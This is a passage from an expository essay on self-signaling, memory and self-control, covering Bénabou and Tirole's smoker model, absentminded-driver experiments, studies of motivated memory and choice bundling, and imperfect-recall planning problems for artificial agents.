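Excuses make no difference in the first two rows because these smokers start with confidence below 2/3, so even a fully excused lapse leaves them too doubtful to try on Sunday. An excuse is worth having for smokers who start with more confidence. Bénabou and Tirole compare Sunday's slice to an employer who is more willing to accept claims of hardship from a trusted employee. More confidence can weaken a smoker's resistance here, though it never did in the one-cost model.

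### How easy excuses make the strong-willed compulsive

Unreliable memory has the opposite effect on a strong-willed smoker if two numbers change. Suppose the weak type's β is 0.5 instead of 0.6, so that no threat to its reputation can make it resist, even on an easy day. Suppose also that a hard day subtracts 5 from the payoff instead of 6. Giving up is still better on a hard day, since it is worth 12 and persevering is worth 11.

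A strong-willed slice weighs an immediate cost of 5 like a later loss of 5/0.8 = 6.25. Persevering gains it 4, so it needs an extra incentive of 2.25. If a lapse would make Sunday's slice smoke instead of trying, the current slice loses 0.9 × (12.75 − 10) = 2.475 by lapsing, which is enough incentive to persevere. On a hard day, when the cost is 6, it needs an extra 3.5, so it gives up regardless of what its successor would think.

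Suppose his self-reputation starts at 0.8 and Sunday's slice knows when a day was hard. A strong-willed slice can then lapse on a hard day, as it should, without damaging that reputation. But if any excuse is plausible, a lapse on a hard day does damage it. Of 100 such smokers, 80 would be strong-willed, and 20 of those would lapse because their day was hard. All 20 weak-willed smokers would lapse whatever the day. Half of those who lapsed would be strong-willed, so a lapse would lower self-reputation to 0.5 and Sunday's slice would smoke.

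The strong-willed slice therefore perseveres, even though it knows that its excuse is genuine. Once all strong-willed slices do this, only weak-willed smokers lapse, so Sunday's slice can treat any lapse as conclusive evidence of weak will. The excuse is equally easy to make in both examples. Weak-willed smokers can hide behind it in the first because many strong-willed smokers also lapse. In the second, the weak-willed use it every day, so it doesn't help a strong-willed smoker who lapses.

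Bénabou and Tirole apply this result to misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. Such people seem to outsiders to care too much about the future, but in the model they act out of fear that they care too little. This is only a suggestion about anorexia, since the model includes nothing specific to eating or weight.

Low confidence can also cause compulsion, even in someone who remembers circumstances perfectly. A smoker whose confidence starts at 0.5 is still at 0.5 after an excused lapse, too low for him to try on Sunday. If he is strong-willed, he can raise his confidence by persevering on a hard day, because a weak-willed slice never would.

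Remembering the circumstances doesn't guarantee that he will excuse his lapse. At 0.8 with ν at 1, there is also an equilibrium in which Sunday's slice accepts no excuses. Strong-willed slices then have to persevere on hard days, so only the weak-willed lapse, which justifies the harsh interpretation. Both types do better if Sunday's slice accepts excuses, but Bénabou and Tirole take no position on whether people can settle on the better equilibrium.

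They regard the opposite effects of easy excuses on weak-willed and strong-willed people as a new and testable prediction. Testing it would require measuring willpower separately from how often people give in, since a compulsive person and a flexible one with the same willpower would give in at different rates.

### When forgetting a lapse helps

If the compulsive smoker could forget his lapses altogether, a strong-willed slice would have no reason to struggle through a hard day. The table gives the value of the whole weekend as judged beforehand, free of temptation, using the payoffs from the compulsion example. Where there are several equilibria, the value is for the one that both types prefer.

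| Initial self-reputation | Remembers lapses and circumstances | Remembers lapses, any excuse plausible | Forgets lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23.7 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 21.4 |

At 0.8, forgetting is best, even better than remembering everything. The strong-willed smoker gives up when he should, and the weak-willed one, who would have lapsed anyway, isn't too discouraged to try again on Sunday. Remembering a lapse could discourage the weak-willed smoker but not deter him.

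Bénabou and Tirole state that forgetting is always better than compulsion if perseverance on hard days isn't worthwhile and a failed attempt is better than none. The second row is a counterexample. A smoker who starts at 0.5 and forgets his lapses stays at 0.5 and smokes on Sunday. Under compulsion, a strong-willed smoker proves his willpower on Saturday and tries again on Sunday. He loses 1 unit on one day in four by proving himself, but gains almost 2.5 from Sunday's attempt. Forgetting helps only if he is confident enough to try without proof.

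The timing of his decision to forget also matters. Schlegel and Sun model forgetting as an extra move that carries no penalty, and the player remembers whether he made it. If the smoker makes this move on Friday, Sunday's slice learns nothing from it. If he waits until he has lapsed, Sunday's slice will remember that he chose to forget something and can guess what it was.

Economists have found similar problems where one person monitors another. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, considers an expert who wants a client to think he is competent. In a version of his example about economic forecasts, boom and slump are equally likely, and half of experts are good. A good expert always recognizes a coming boom but can only guess before a slump, while a bad expert always has to guess.

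If the client sees only whether the forecast was right, the expert does best to follow his own signal and is right 5/8 of the time. If the client also sees the forecast, predicting a slump makes the expert look bad, because bad experts get the slump signal more often. The expert then gives the same forecast whatever his signal, so he is right only half the time and the client learns nothing about his ability.

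The strong-willed slice makes a similar sacrifice. It knows that the day is hard but acts as if it didn't, because its successor will see the act but not the circumstances. Better monitoring of acts can therefore do harm when monitoring of circumstances is poor. Prat finds that observing consequences, unlike observing acts, helps the client. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that even observing consequences can fail to help if some mistakes do more harm than others.

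In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), the wish to look good destroys all the gains from a relationship. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Levine, Ely and Fudenberg) traces such losses to two conditions: observers can refuse to take part, and any act that would persuade them to take part may also be misread as a bad sign. Sunday's slice can also refuse to take part, by smoking at once.

### A journal with blank pages

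A written record could replace an unreliable memory, but a time-slice that has lapsed seems to have a strong reason to falsify it. Bénabou and Tirole examine this problem in the one-cost model, where every craving costs 3 and the weak type's β is 0.6. Suppose the smoker starts at 0.4 and remembers a lapse with probability 0.8.

On Saturday evening he can write in a journal that he persevered, write that he gave up, or leave the page blank. A blank page takes no effort, a true entry takes effort worth 0.4, and a false one takes effort worth F, because he has to invent a convincing story. On Sunday morning he reads the journal with probability μ = 0.95. If he gave up, there is also a 0.8 chance that something else, such as an empty packet, reminds him of it.

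In their equilibrium, a slice that persevered writes this down and a slice that lapsed leaves the page blank. Sunday's slice knows that an earlier slice would have recorded a success, so it correctly infers a lapse from a blank page. A written confession would take effort and add no information.

A lapsed slice could still lie. A false entry helps only if Sunday's slice reads the journal and finds no other evidence of the lapse, so lying doesn't pay if

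F/β > δ(1 − λ)μ(b − a).

The left side is the effort of lying as it feels to a weak-willed slice that evening. The right side is the most the slice could gain by lying, which is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 2, or about 0.34. The effort of making a false entry must therefore exceed about 0.21. A false entry can still take less effort than a true one, because other evidence would usually expose the lie.

The equilibrium also requires Sunday's slice to respond in a particular way. If it reads of a success and finds no evidence against it, it tries 97% of the time. If it finds a blank page, or doesn't open the journal, it smokes. This is how the journal changes his behavior:

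| | Without a journal | With a journal |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed smoker perseveres on Saturday | 58% | 67% |
| Strong-willed smoker tries on Sunday | 69% | 93% |
| Weak-willed smoker tries on Sunday | 46% | 62% |

Keeping a journal improves self-control on Saturday because a written success rules out a forgotten lapse, while simply remembering no lapse does not. More weak-willed people can therefore persevere before a written success loses its value as a sign of willpower.

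The journal can also help people with very little confidence. A weak-willed smoker whose confidence starts at 0.1 never perseveres without the journal, but perseveres one time in nine with it.

Bénabou and Tirole prove (Proposition 4) that both types are better off with the journal under their conditions. For the smoker who starts at 0.4, the average gain is about 0.15 after subtracting the effort of writing, so he should keep a journal only if the trouble of starting one is less than that.

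The conditions are strict. Writing a true entry must take little enough effort that a weak-willed slice still finds it worthwhile to persevere and write, but not too little. With these payoffs, the effort of writing must be between about 0.38 and 0.43, and he must read the journal more than 90% of the time. If writing took no effort, Sunday's slice would try only 56% of the time after a success, less than without a journal. Sunday's slice tries just often enough to make persevering and writing worthwhile for a weak-willed slice, so the less effort these take on Saturday, the less often Sunday's slice tries. The improvement on Saturday doesn't depend on this odd balance and is the more believable part of the result.

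The journal also works only because he can see when a page is blank. Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies sellers who can pay to erase bad reviews. Buyers see the remaining reviews but not how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business. Some sellers are always honest, and the rest supply bad products and erase the reviews whenever that is profitable.

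Buyers trust a seller more if its good record is longer. But a dishonest seller that stays in business long enough earns little more than it would with no reputation, even if buyers think that few sellers are dishonest. An old seller that has erased many reviews looks like a new honest one, so a short good record earns little trust. The smoker, by contrast, knows that there was a Saturday, so he would notice if its entry were missing. If he kept his journal on loose, undated sheets and lost track of the days, he could throw away the bad sheets and later be unable to tell, like the buyers, whether a short good record was complete.

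### Resolutions, confessions and excuses

People can monitor their own behavior without keeping a written journal. Bénabou and Tirole treat a resolution as a rule about behavior combined with a commitment to check whether one has kept it, for example by reflecting each evening. Self-help groups and church confession work partly in this way. They can't stop a drinker from drinking, but attending makes him think about what he did, even if he lies about it.

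He could also record how hard the day was, which would raise ν. This record is harder to keep honest, because a slice that gave up on an easy day would like to write that the craving was terrible, and an empty packet can't disprove this. Bénabou and Tirole say their results extend to an "examination of conscience" about one's motives, but they don't work out the equilibrium.

If anyone can find an excuse by looking long enough, a person is sometimes better off with a rule against examining his circumstances for one. The rule can enforce itself if, after breaking it, he would remember having looked and conclude that he had no real excuse.

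He can also make excuses in advance. Ainslie uses the term "lapse districts" for areas of life where a person accepts that he is hopeless. If a man tells himself that dieting is unusually hard for him, a lapse at dinner need not shake his confidence at work, but he has also given up on dieting.

### Records when every slice wants the truth

Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who immediately wrote down any fact that contradicted his results because he found that he forgot such facts more easily than favorable ones. Darwin recorded the kind of unfavorable news that the smoker leaves out. He could trust his notes because he wanted his later slices to know the truth. The smoker would also willingly record his lapses if a failed attempt were worse than none, because he would then want to warn a weak-willed later slice not to try.

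The absentminded driver is in Darwin's position. Suppose he decides at the bar to move a coin from his left pocket to his right as he passes the first exit. At any intersection he can then check his pockets, continuing if the coin is on the left and exiting to get home if it is on the right. This raises his payoff from 4/3 to 4, the full gain that Berker and colleagues attribute to perfect recall, so the coin would be worth using even if it took as much as 8/3 off that payoff.

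The driver needs no incentive to be honest, because a false marker would hurt the slice that left it as much as the slice that read it. If he moved the coin too early, he would take the first exit and get nothing. His slices only need to agree on what the coin means, which he can settle at the bar. If the later slice ignored the coin, the earlier one would have no reason to move it.

Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that people can influence what they remember, but they rule out memory aids to set aside the question of how much memory is worth acquiring. Their puzzle depends on this restriction, since a driver could use a coin in his pocket to keep track of which intersection he had reached. The smoker can keep a notebook and still be unable to rely on what he reads in it, unless he has a strong enough reason not to lie when he writes.

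## Experiments on memory, self-inference and self-control

Experimenters who study absentmindedness have to keep their subjects from tracking where they are, while making sure the subjects understand the problem. A driver who can move a coin from one pocket to the other can use it to track his position, so he is no longer absentminded. Experiments on self-signaling have a different difficulty, since people have many reasons to behave well besides what they learn about themselves from their behavior.

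### Absentminded drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, thought that standard experimental methods could not make anyone absentminded, so they tested Gilboa's two-agent version of the puzzle. Each member of a pair made the choice at one exit without knowing which exit it was or whether the partner had already acted. When partners changed at random, subjects behaved much as they would have under the plan made at the bar. When partners stayed the same, one learned to exit and the other to stay on the road, as Deck and Sarangi (2006) report in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*. Piccione and Rubinstein had raised this equilibrium as an objection to Gilboa's approach.

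Deck and Sarangi made people forget by keeping them busy. They had 54 students make 30 decisions each on handheld computers, often in noisy places such as the student union. For each decision, a student had five seconds to look at a highway map with three payoffs and choose to exit or stay, and could also earn 10 cents in that time by matching a letter. Each of 15 maps appeared twice. The first choice on a map applied to its first exit and the second choice to its second exit, so a student who did not recognize a map was in the same position as the absent-minded driver.

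The students seem to have really forgotten the maps. In a memory test afterwards, they judged 7.5 out of 14 maps correctly on average, when guessing would have given 7. They recognized 63% of the maps they had seen, but also thought they had seen 55% of the new ones.

On one map, the payoffs were 1 for the first exit, 5 for the second and 2 for reaching the end, which is the driver's problem with 1 added to every payoff. The best plan is to exit a third of the time, but students exited 65% of the time, close to the two-thirds that the driver chooses when he first reconsiders his plan at an intersection. On another map, with payoffs of 2, 5 and 3, a driver who reconsidered would exit 63% of the time, and students exited about 74% of the time.

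However, 64% of students also took the first exit on a map that pays 2, 5 and 4, where a driver should always stay, both when planning and when reconsidering. Only 36% took it on a map that pays 1, 4 and 3, where each payoff is only 1 lower. Decisions made in five seconds are probably too erratic to show which theory of the driver people follow.

Deck and Sarangi also asked students to plan by choosing one action for both exits of a map. On the map that paid 1, 5 and 2, 54% planned to stay but had earlier taken the first exit. In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) point out a flaw in this comparison. Students could mix exiting and staying when deciding one exit at a time, but not when planning. Their choices in the two tasks could therefore differ even if their reasoning never changed.

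Levati and colleagues removed this flaw in an experiment with 144 students in Jena. Participants chose how many of the 100 balls in an imaginary urn were marked "exit" rather than "continue", and a computer drew a ball at each intersection. In the planning stage, they chose one urn for both intersections of each map. Later they saw each map twice in a run of 144 decisions and chose an urn each time. They had no time limit, but the maps were hard to tell apart because each set of payoffs appeared in four background colors.

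For half the participants, the first choice on a map counted for the first exit and the second for the second exit. For the others, the computer decided at random which choice counted for which exit, so even a perfect memory could not have told them where they were. Half of each group also had to guess which exit they were at and bet on the guess. One map had payoffs of 0, 40 and 10, ten times the driver's own. The best plan there is to continue with probability 67%, which the driver would cut to 33% on reconsidering. This is what participants chose:

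| How the two choices counted | Had to guess the exit | Planned probability of continuing | Probability at the intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | No | 77% | 53% |
| In order | Yes | 78% | 44% |
| At random | No | 80% | 76% |
| At random | Yes | 74% | 69% |

Ten maps had the structure of the driver's problem. On all ten, participants in all four groups continued less often than they had planned, and 37 of the 40 differences were significant at the 10% level. On average, the probability of continuing fell to 69% of its planned value when the choices counted in order and to 85% when they counted at random.

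Part of the larger drop may have a sensible explanation. If the choices count in order, a map seen early in the session is probably new, so it makes sense to continue more often early on and exit more often later, as participants did. The random groups had no such clue, so their drop to 85% is better evidence that people abandon their plans at the intersection. That evidence is still imperfect, because everyone planned first and acted second, in a session that lasted about two hours.

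The experiment also suggests that people depart from their plans for a different reason from the one Piccione and Rubinstein describe. In the random groups, participants' guesses about which exit they were at were no better than chance, but they acted on them anyway. On the map in the table, they continued with probability 75% when they guessed that they were at the first exit and 59% when they guessed the second. On another map, the first exit paid 50, the second paid 10 and continuing past both paid 30, so the best rule was always to exit. Participants planned to continue only 2% of the time but did so 23% of the time at the intersections. Continuing would be right for someone who knew she was at the second exit. Levati and colleagues conclude that absentminded people partly behave as though they knew where they were. To that extent, they depart from the plan without weighing the chances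 of being at each exit.

### Acting to get good news

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports the best-known experiment on self-signaling. Thirty-eight undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercising. Before the second immersion, some students heard that exercise raises the cold tolerance of people with healthy hearts, and others heard that exercise lowers it. The first group then kept their arms in the water longer than before and the second group took them out sooner, although doing so could not change the state of their hearts.

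Most of the students denied trying to change their tolerance, and those who denied it were more likely to conclude that their hearts were healthy. This fits the argument that a person who knows why she acted should discount the act as evidence. But the sample was small. Only minutes passed between the two immersions, so the students had no time to forget their motives, and no later decision depended on what they concluded. The result is therefore closer to Bodner and Prelec's model, in which people enjoy good news about themselves for its own sake, than to Bénabou and Tirole's.

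In *Pay-What-You-Want, Identity, and Self-Signaling in Markets* (2012), Gneezy and colleagues report similar behavior in field experiments where customers could sometimes name their own price. Fewer people bought the product when they could name the price than when it was fixed at a low level, although they could have paid that low price or less. Gneezy and colleagues think people would rather go without than see themselves as cheap. At a restaurant where guests chose what to pay, those who paid anonymously gave more than those whom the staff could observe, which is hard to explain by a wish to impress others.

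People also avoid information that would make a selfish choice look selfish. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let subjects choose between taking $6 and taking $5. In one version, taking the $6 visibly cost another person $4, and about three-quarters of subjects took the $5. In a second version, the $6 option might either harm or help the other person, and subjects could click a button to find out which, at no charge. More than four in ten did not click. A later time-slice that remembers taking $6 without knowing the consequences has weaker evidence of selfishness than one that remembers taking it knowingly, though choosing not to look is also evidence of selfishness.

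Grossman and van der Weele (2017) model this trade-off in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* and test it with a similar game. Many of their subjects were unwilling to look before making an ethical choice but willing to look afterwards, and some paid to remain ignorant. People protecting their self-image would be expected to do this, but subjects can have other reasons for not looking, such as inattention or a wish to finish quickly. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran control conditions that kept the structure of the task but removed the threat to a subject's image. With more than 6,000 subjects, they found that image concerns cause some of the avoidance, but much less than earlier work had suggested.

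According to *How Self-Control Shapes the Meaning of Choice* (2017), people usually take a choice as a sign of what they like, but less so when they see it as an exercise of self-control. A woman who resists the fries and orders salad learns little about whether she likes salad. This is compatible with Bénabou and Tirole's theory, in which she would learn something about her willpower instead, but it can't confirm that she does, because the evidence is about inferred tastes.

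### Whether people treat a choice as a precedent

The smoker in the two-day model resists on Saturday because a lapse would change what he does on Sunday. Kirby and Guastello (2001) tested whether people connect their choices over time in this way. For each subject, they first found two sums of money that produced a preference reversal. The subject preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum when both were delayed by ten more days. They then offered the same immediate choice again and truthfully told the subject that it would recur in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. The subject could choose differently each time.

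Bénabou and Tirole report that knowing this was enough to make 33% of subjects switch to the larger, later sum. In a second condition, subjects also heard that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time, and 46% switched, but the sample was too small for this difference to be statistically significant. In a third condition, a single choice settled all five occasions, and 84% switched.

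Adding up the discounted payments can explain the last figure without self-inference. Suppose a payment D days away is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.1D. Then $15 in six days is worth $9.38, so a subject prefers $10 today. If both payments are ten days further away, the $15 is worth $5.77 and the $10 only $5.00, so she would rather wait. Over the five occasions, always waiting is worth $25.25 and never waiting $22.83. If she has to decide for the whole series at once, she waits, because the four later occasions outweigh the first.

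A subject who can choose afresh each time has no such reason to wait, unless she thinks that today's choice is connected to the later ones. Even a weak connection can be enough. In the example, she gives up about 62 cents by waiting today and would gain $3.04 by waiting on all four later occasions. Waiting today is therefore worthwhile if it makes her 21 percentage points more likely to wait each time after that. The 33% who switched presumably believed in such a connection, but the experiment does not show which kind. They may have feared losing confidence in themselves, as in the reputation model, or expected to form a habit. They may also have reasoned evidentially, taking the present choice as a sign of later ones that it did not cause.

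Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, tested the adding-up explanation more strictly. In earlier experiments, a series of payments also added up to more money than a single payment, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Stein and Madden therefore kept the totals at $500 and $1,000 and split them into one, three or nine payments. Their 252 online participants made hypothetical choices, each of which fixed the whole series. They were willing to wait longer when there were more payments. On average, their choices did not differ significantly from what the adding-up formula predicted from their choices about single payments, though the data could not rule out a small discrepancy.

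Experiments with animals have also found more patience when one choice produces a longer series of rewards, and self-signaling is unlikely to be the reason. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that, in cigarette smokers, bundling increases the weight of delayed losses more than delayed gains. This may matter for someone deciding whether to quit, since much of the benefit of quitting is avoiding future losses.

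Adding up therefore seems to account for most of the effect when one choice binds the whole series, so evidence for self-inference has to come from the conditions in which subjects remained free to make each later choice. The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (2019) describes a second experiment, by Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, that used Kirby and Guastello's three conditions. In both experiments, subjects became more patient when the experimenters suggested that the first choice would predict the later ones, and more patient still when it determined them. Three of the four bundling experiments in the review increased patience.

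Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found the opposite of a precedent effect. They offered 80 students a free rental of either an enriching film or a merely fun one. Of those who thought this was their only choice, 57.5% picked a fun film, compared with 80% of those who knew they would choose again the following week. In a second experiment, 60 women at a business school chose between serious and gossipy magazines. Of those who knew of only one choice, 53% chose gossip, compared with 83% of those who expected another.

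Khan and Dhar think that the prospect of choosing again gives people an excuse, since they expect to be good next time. In a related experiment, 67% of women predicted that they would pick a serious magazine the following week, but only 36% of a comparable group did so when the time came. Another experiment offered 90 women a large cookie or a plain fat-free yogurt. Those who expected the same choice again anticipated less guilt from the cookie (3.2 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale) and were more likely to take it (83% against 57%). The prospect of choosing a film the following week had no significant effect on anticipated guilt or on the choice, so a future choice seems to provide an excuse only in the same area of life.

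In the magazine experiment, the women who knew about the second choice chose gossip magazines 68% of the time over the two weeks, compared with 47% for the others. They did not make up for their indulgence, as they would have if they had simply wanted variety and had the treat first. They were also more likely to make the same kind of choice twice (63% against 33%), so their first choice predicted the second better than they assumed.

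These results seriously challenge the idea that people generally see their choices as precedents. Khan and Dhar suggest that the idea may hold for addictions and other habits, where people expect to repeat themselves, but not for dinners and films. That does not fully explain the conflict with Kirby and Guastello, whose subjects chose between sums of money. Those subjects also had at least as much reason to make excuses, since each had already shown a preference for waiting on later occasions. The length of the series may explain the conflict, because Kirby and Guastello used five choices instead of two, which leaves less room to plan on being good later, but neither experiment varied the length.

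In the reputation model, the difference would come from how people expect a lapse to affect their later choices. Someone who is sure she will choose the yogurt next week, whatever she eats today, has no reputation at stake and can eat the cookie, whereas a smoker who fears that one cigarette will end his attempt to quit has a great deal at stake. An experiment could test this by measuring these expectations before the first choice.

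Some evidence also supports the model's claim that people can be too strict with themselves. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments by Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in which subjects chose in advance which prize they would receive if they won a lottery. About a quarter preferred a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal to cash of equal or greater value, although they could have bought the luxury with it. When the alternative to cash was credit toward grocery bills, 92% took the cash. The subjects who chose the luxury explained that they would have spent the cash on necessities such as rent. They expected later slices to be too frugal and wanted to commit them to some enjoyment, but their answers do not show that the frugality came from a fear of seeming weak.

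### Misremembering selfishness and failure

The recall probability λ in the reputation model allows for people who forget their lapses and remember their successes. Several experiments have tested for this bias by comparing what people recall with a record of what they did.

In Saucet and Villeval's *Motivated Memory in Dictator Games* (2019), subjects divided money between themselves and others and later tried to recall the amounts the others received. They remembered their generous choices better than their selfish ones. The difference disappeared when a computer made the choices at random, so the cause was not simply that generous amounts are easier to remember. Paying subjects for accurate answers improved their recall of generous choices but not of selfish ones.

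In *Motivated Misremembering of Selfish Decisions* (2020), Carlson and colleagues report five experiments with more than 3,000 people, who tended to recall giving more than they had. The error occurred mainly in those who had given less than they considered fair, and it persisted even when accurate recall earned them money. It disappeared when people did not feel responsible for having been unfair.

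In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann 2020), subjects took an intelligence test and learned how they had done compared with some of the others in their group. At first, both good and bad news changed their opinion of themselves. A month later, the good news still had an effect, but the effect of the bad news had largely faded, and subjects were worse at recalling bad news than good. Incentives for accuracy reduced this bias.

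The three experiments gave different results on whether payment restores accurate memory. If it does, as in Zimmermann's experiment, people had still stored the bad news but avoided retrieving it, which would fit Bénabou and Tirole's account of how people suppress bad news. If it doesn't, the memory may be gone, or people may value their self-image more than the money on offer.

Outside the laboratory, *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studied managers who competed repeatedly for bonuses and learned their ranking each time. The managers remembered their past rankings as better than they were and predicted future rankings that were too high. Those who remembered their rankings more favorably also tended to make more overconfident predictions. This is only a correlation, and confidence may itself lead people to remember their results more favorably.

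### From a forgotten motive to a later choice

In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, people forget the motive for a choice, draw a conclusion about their willpower, and choose differently later as a result. The memory experiments are relevant to the forgetting, but they mostly show that people misremember acts and results rather than motives. The evidence that feelings fade faster than facts comes from research on pain and craving, which did not go on to test people's willpower. Quattrone and Tversky's students and the subjects who avoided information acted as if they cared what their behavior told them about themselves, but the beliefs they wanted to hold were about their health or generosity, not their willpower. Kirby and Guastello came closest to connecting one choice with later ones, since their subjects changed a present choice when they knew that similar ones would follow. However, the researchers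 did not manipulate what subjects remembered about their motives or measure what they believed about their willpower.

In 2004 Bénabou and Tirole wrote that no study had focused directly on whether self-reputation holds people to their rules. The later experiments on bundling, excuses and memory each leave out at least one of the three steps. A direct test would have to vary people's memory of their motive without changing their memory of the act. For example, experimenters could record how strong a craving smokers felt when they gave in, remind half of them a week later how strong it was, and offer all of them another chance to abstain. If the theory is right, the reminder should make smokers who gave in to a strong craving more willing to try again, and those who gave in to a weak one less willing.

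## Artificial agents that do not remember their other episodes

Experimenters can remind a smoker of a craving, but they can't decide exactly what he will remember the way a programmer can with a program. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* points out that human memory is hard to predict and therefore hard to model, whereas it is clear what an artificial agent will remember in the cases that matter. But computers have plenty of reliable memory, so it is less clear why an artificial agent should forget anything.

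### One program on many occasions

One reason is privacy. The same paper describes an assistant that takes over a car when the human driver makes a major error. The assistant has to judge how good the driver is in general, but it is not allowed to store information about him, so it can't tell how many such errors he has made before. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors. Patients would hesitate to tell it their HIV status unless its designers made it delete what it learned about unsuitable candidates.

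Artificial agents may also lack memory of their other episodes because one program can run in many places. Its copies may be unable to communicate, so each acts without knowing what the others have seen. A program may also act in a simulation and later in the real world, without access to what happened in the simulation. Researchers can treat all these runs as one player with imperfect recall, because the same code makes every choice in pursuit of the same goal. Isbell treated an organization as a single forgetful player for a similar reason. The approach would not suit two copies that negotiate for opposing clients, since they share their code but not their payoffs.

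The 2023 paper's main example is a recommendation system installed on many people's phones. The phones contact the developer only once a day, and the developer wants to use the time in between to find out which content people like. If the program follows a fixed rule, every phone shows the same content and the developer learns very little. If each of ten phones instead chooses between two videos by a fair coin toss, the chance that all ten show the same video is only 1 in 512.

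The ten choices follow one another along a single path in the decision tree and belong to the same information set, so the program is absentminded in the same way as the driver, which is why randomizing helps. If the phones had serial numbers that the program could read, it could show one video on odd-numbered phones and the other on even-numbered phones, without randomizing.

Copies that know their own roles are more like a team. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* that a player who forgets is equivalent to a team whose members cannot communicate during play. Two bridge partners, for example, can be treated as one player who forgets the first hand when playing the second. The equivalence assumes that players always know how many moves there have been, which rules out absentmindedness, so it does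 not cover the ten identical phones.

### Searching for good plans

For decades, researchers studied absentmindedness with pen and paper. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* provides the first set of test problems for computers. The 61 problems come from three families, and their trees have between 86 and about 23 million points.

In the 20 simulation problems, an agent acts one or more times in a simulation and then in reality, and can't tell which is which. One of its two actions ends the run if taken in the simulation.

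In the 23 detection problems, an agent searches a network of candidates for hidden groups of suitable ones. It remembers the suitable candidates it finds but forgets having checked the others. One version resembles the game Battleship, played by someone who forgets every miss. With four cells, one hidden ship and four shots, a player who remembers misses is certain to hit, while one who forgets them does best to shoot at random and hits 68% of the time.

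The 18 remaining problems have randomly generated trees and payoffs, which guards against choosing examples that happen to suit one method.

The researchers first tried Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes. It finished on only 17 of the 61 problems, all of them small. On a simulation problem with about 34,000 points it took an hour and 42 minutes, whereas a simpler method reached the same payoff in under three seconds.

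The simpler methods start from a random plan and improve it step by step. Gradient descent shifts the agent's action probabilities in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest, with a chosen step size. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much the agent would have gained by favoring it. It then chooses actions in proportion to these totals, ignoring negative ones.

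In the absentminded driver problem, suppose the best probability of continuing is 2/3, and gradient descent and regret matching both start at 1/2. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to 0.55, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.63. With a step size of 1, it jumps back and forth between always continuing and always exiting and never settles. Regret matching has no step size to choose. It moves to 1, 0.25, 0.73 and 0.66, so it overshoots badly at first, but by the fourth step it is closer to 2/3 than gradient descent is with either step size.

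In the table, a method counts as converged if it has come very close to a causal equilibrium, where the agent can't gain by changing its action on a single visit. The last column gives the number of problems on which no other method found a better plan.

| Method | Converged | Best plan found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 of 61 | 22 of 61 |
| Gradient descent | 44 of 61 | 27 of 61 |
| AMSGrad | 60 of 61 | 37 of 61 |
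| Regret matching | 51 of 61 | 43 of 61 |
| Regret matching+ | 55 of 61 | 43 of 61 |

AMSGrad is a form of gradient descent that adjusts its step sizes, and regret matching+ resets negative regret totals to zero after each round. AMSGrad converged most often, but the researchers tried 27 settings on each problem and reported the best, whereas regret matching needed no tuning. AMSGrad also tended to stop at worse plans. On a detection problem with 2.2 million points, it finished in 23 minutes with a plan worth 15.87, while regret matching took over two hours and found one worth 16.36.

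A causal equilibrium need not be the best plan. On a random problem with about 7,000 points, Gurobi proved that the best plan was worth 0.53, while the other methods typically found plans worth 0.49 or 0.50. On another with about 42,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time, but its plan was worth 0.69, compared with 0.65 for regret matching and 0.55 for plain gradient descent.

The loss can be much greater. In an example from the paper's appendix, with illustrative numbers filled in, an agent that continues with probability p has an expected payoff of

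10p²⁰ − 2p¹⁰ + 0.1.

Always continuing is worth 8.1 and never continuing is worth 0.1. But the payoff falls as p rises from 0 to about 0.79, so any method that starts in that range and adjusts p in small steps to raise the payoff ends at p = 0. A random starting point leads there 79% of the time. The agent is then stuck like the two slices that settled on the mediocre restaurant, because it can do better only by changing what it does on many visits at once.

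These results concern problems small enough for a computer to list every point in the tree. The paper leaves to future work the larger problems that would require modern learning methods.

### What self-signaling would require of a program

The agents in these problems forget facts, choices and their place in the sequence, but they have nothing to learn about their own character. The papers on them do not discuss self-signaling, so applying Bénabou and Tirole's theory to a program is an analogy.

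Suppose a programming assistant keeps notes between sessions. Yesterday the user told it to ask for permission before deleting some files, and it did, but its note records only that it asked, not that it was told to. If today's session infers from the note that the assistant is cautious and therefore acts more cautiously, that is self-perception in Bem's sense. It would be self-signaling only if yesterday's session had asked partly to produce this effect.

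For the analogy to hold, the assistant would need a record of its acts that leaves out the reasons, and it would have to be uncertain about its own dispositions. Its inferences about itself would have to change its later choices. In yesterday's session, the assistant would also need a reason to influence today's, as the smoker has when he wants to keep trying to quit. Experiments on language models are mostly relevant to whether a record of past acts changes later choices.

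### Inference about oneself or continuation of a text

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, given the text so far. That text, called the context, includes the model's own earlier answers. If those answers influence later ones, the model may have inferred something about itself from them, or it may simply have continued their pattern.

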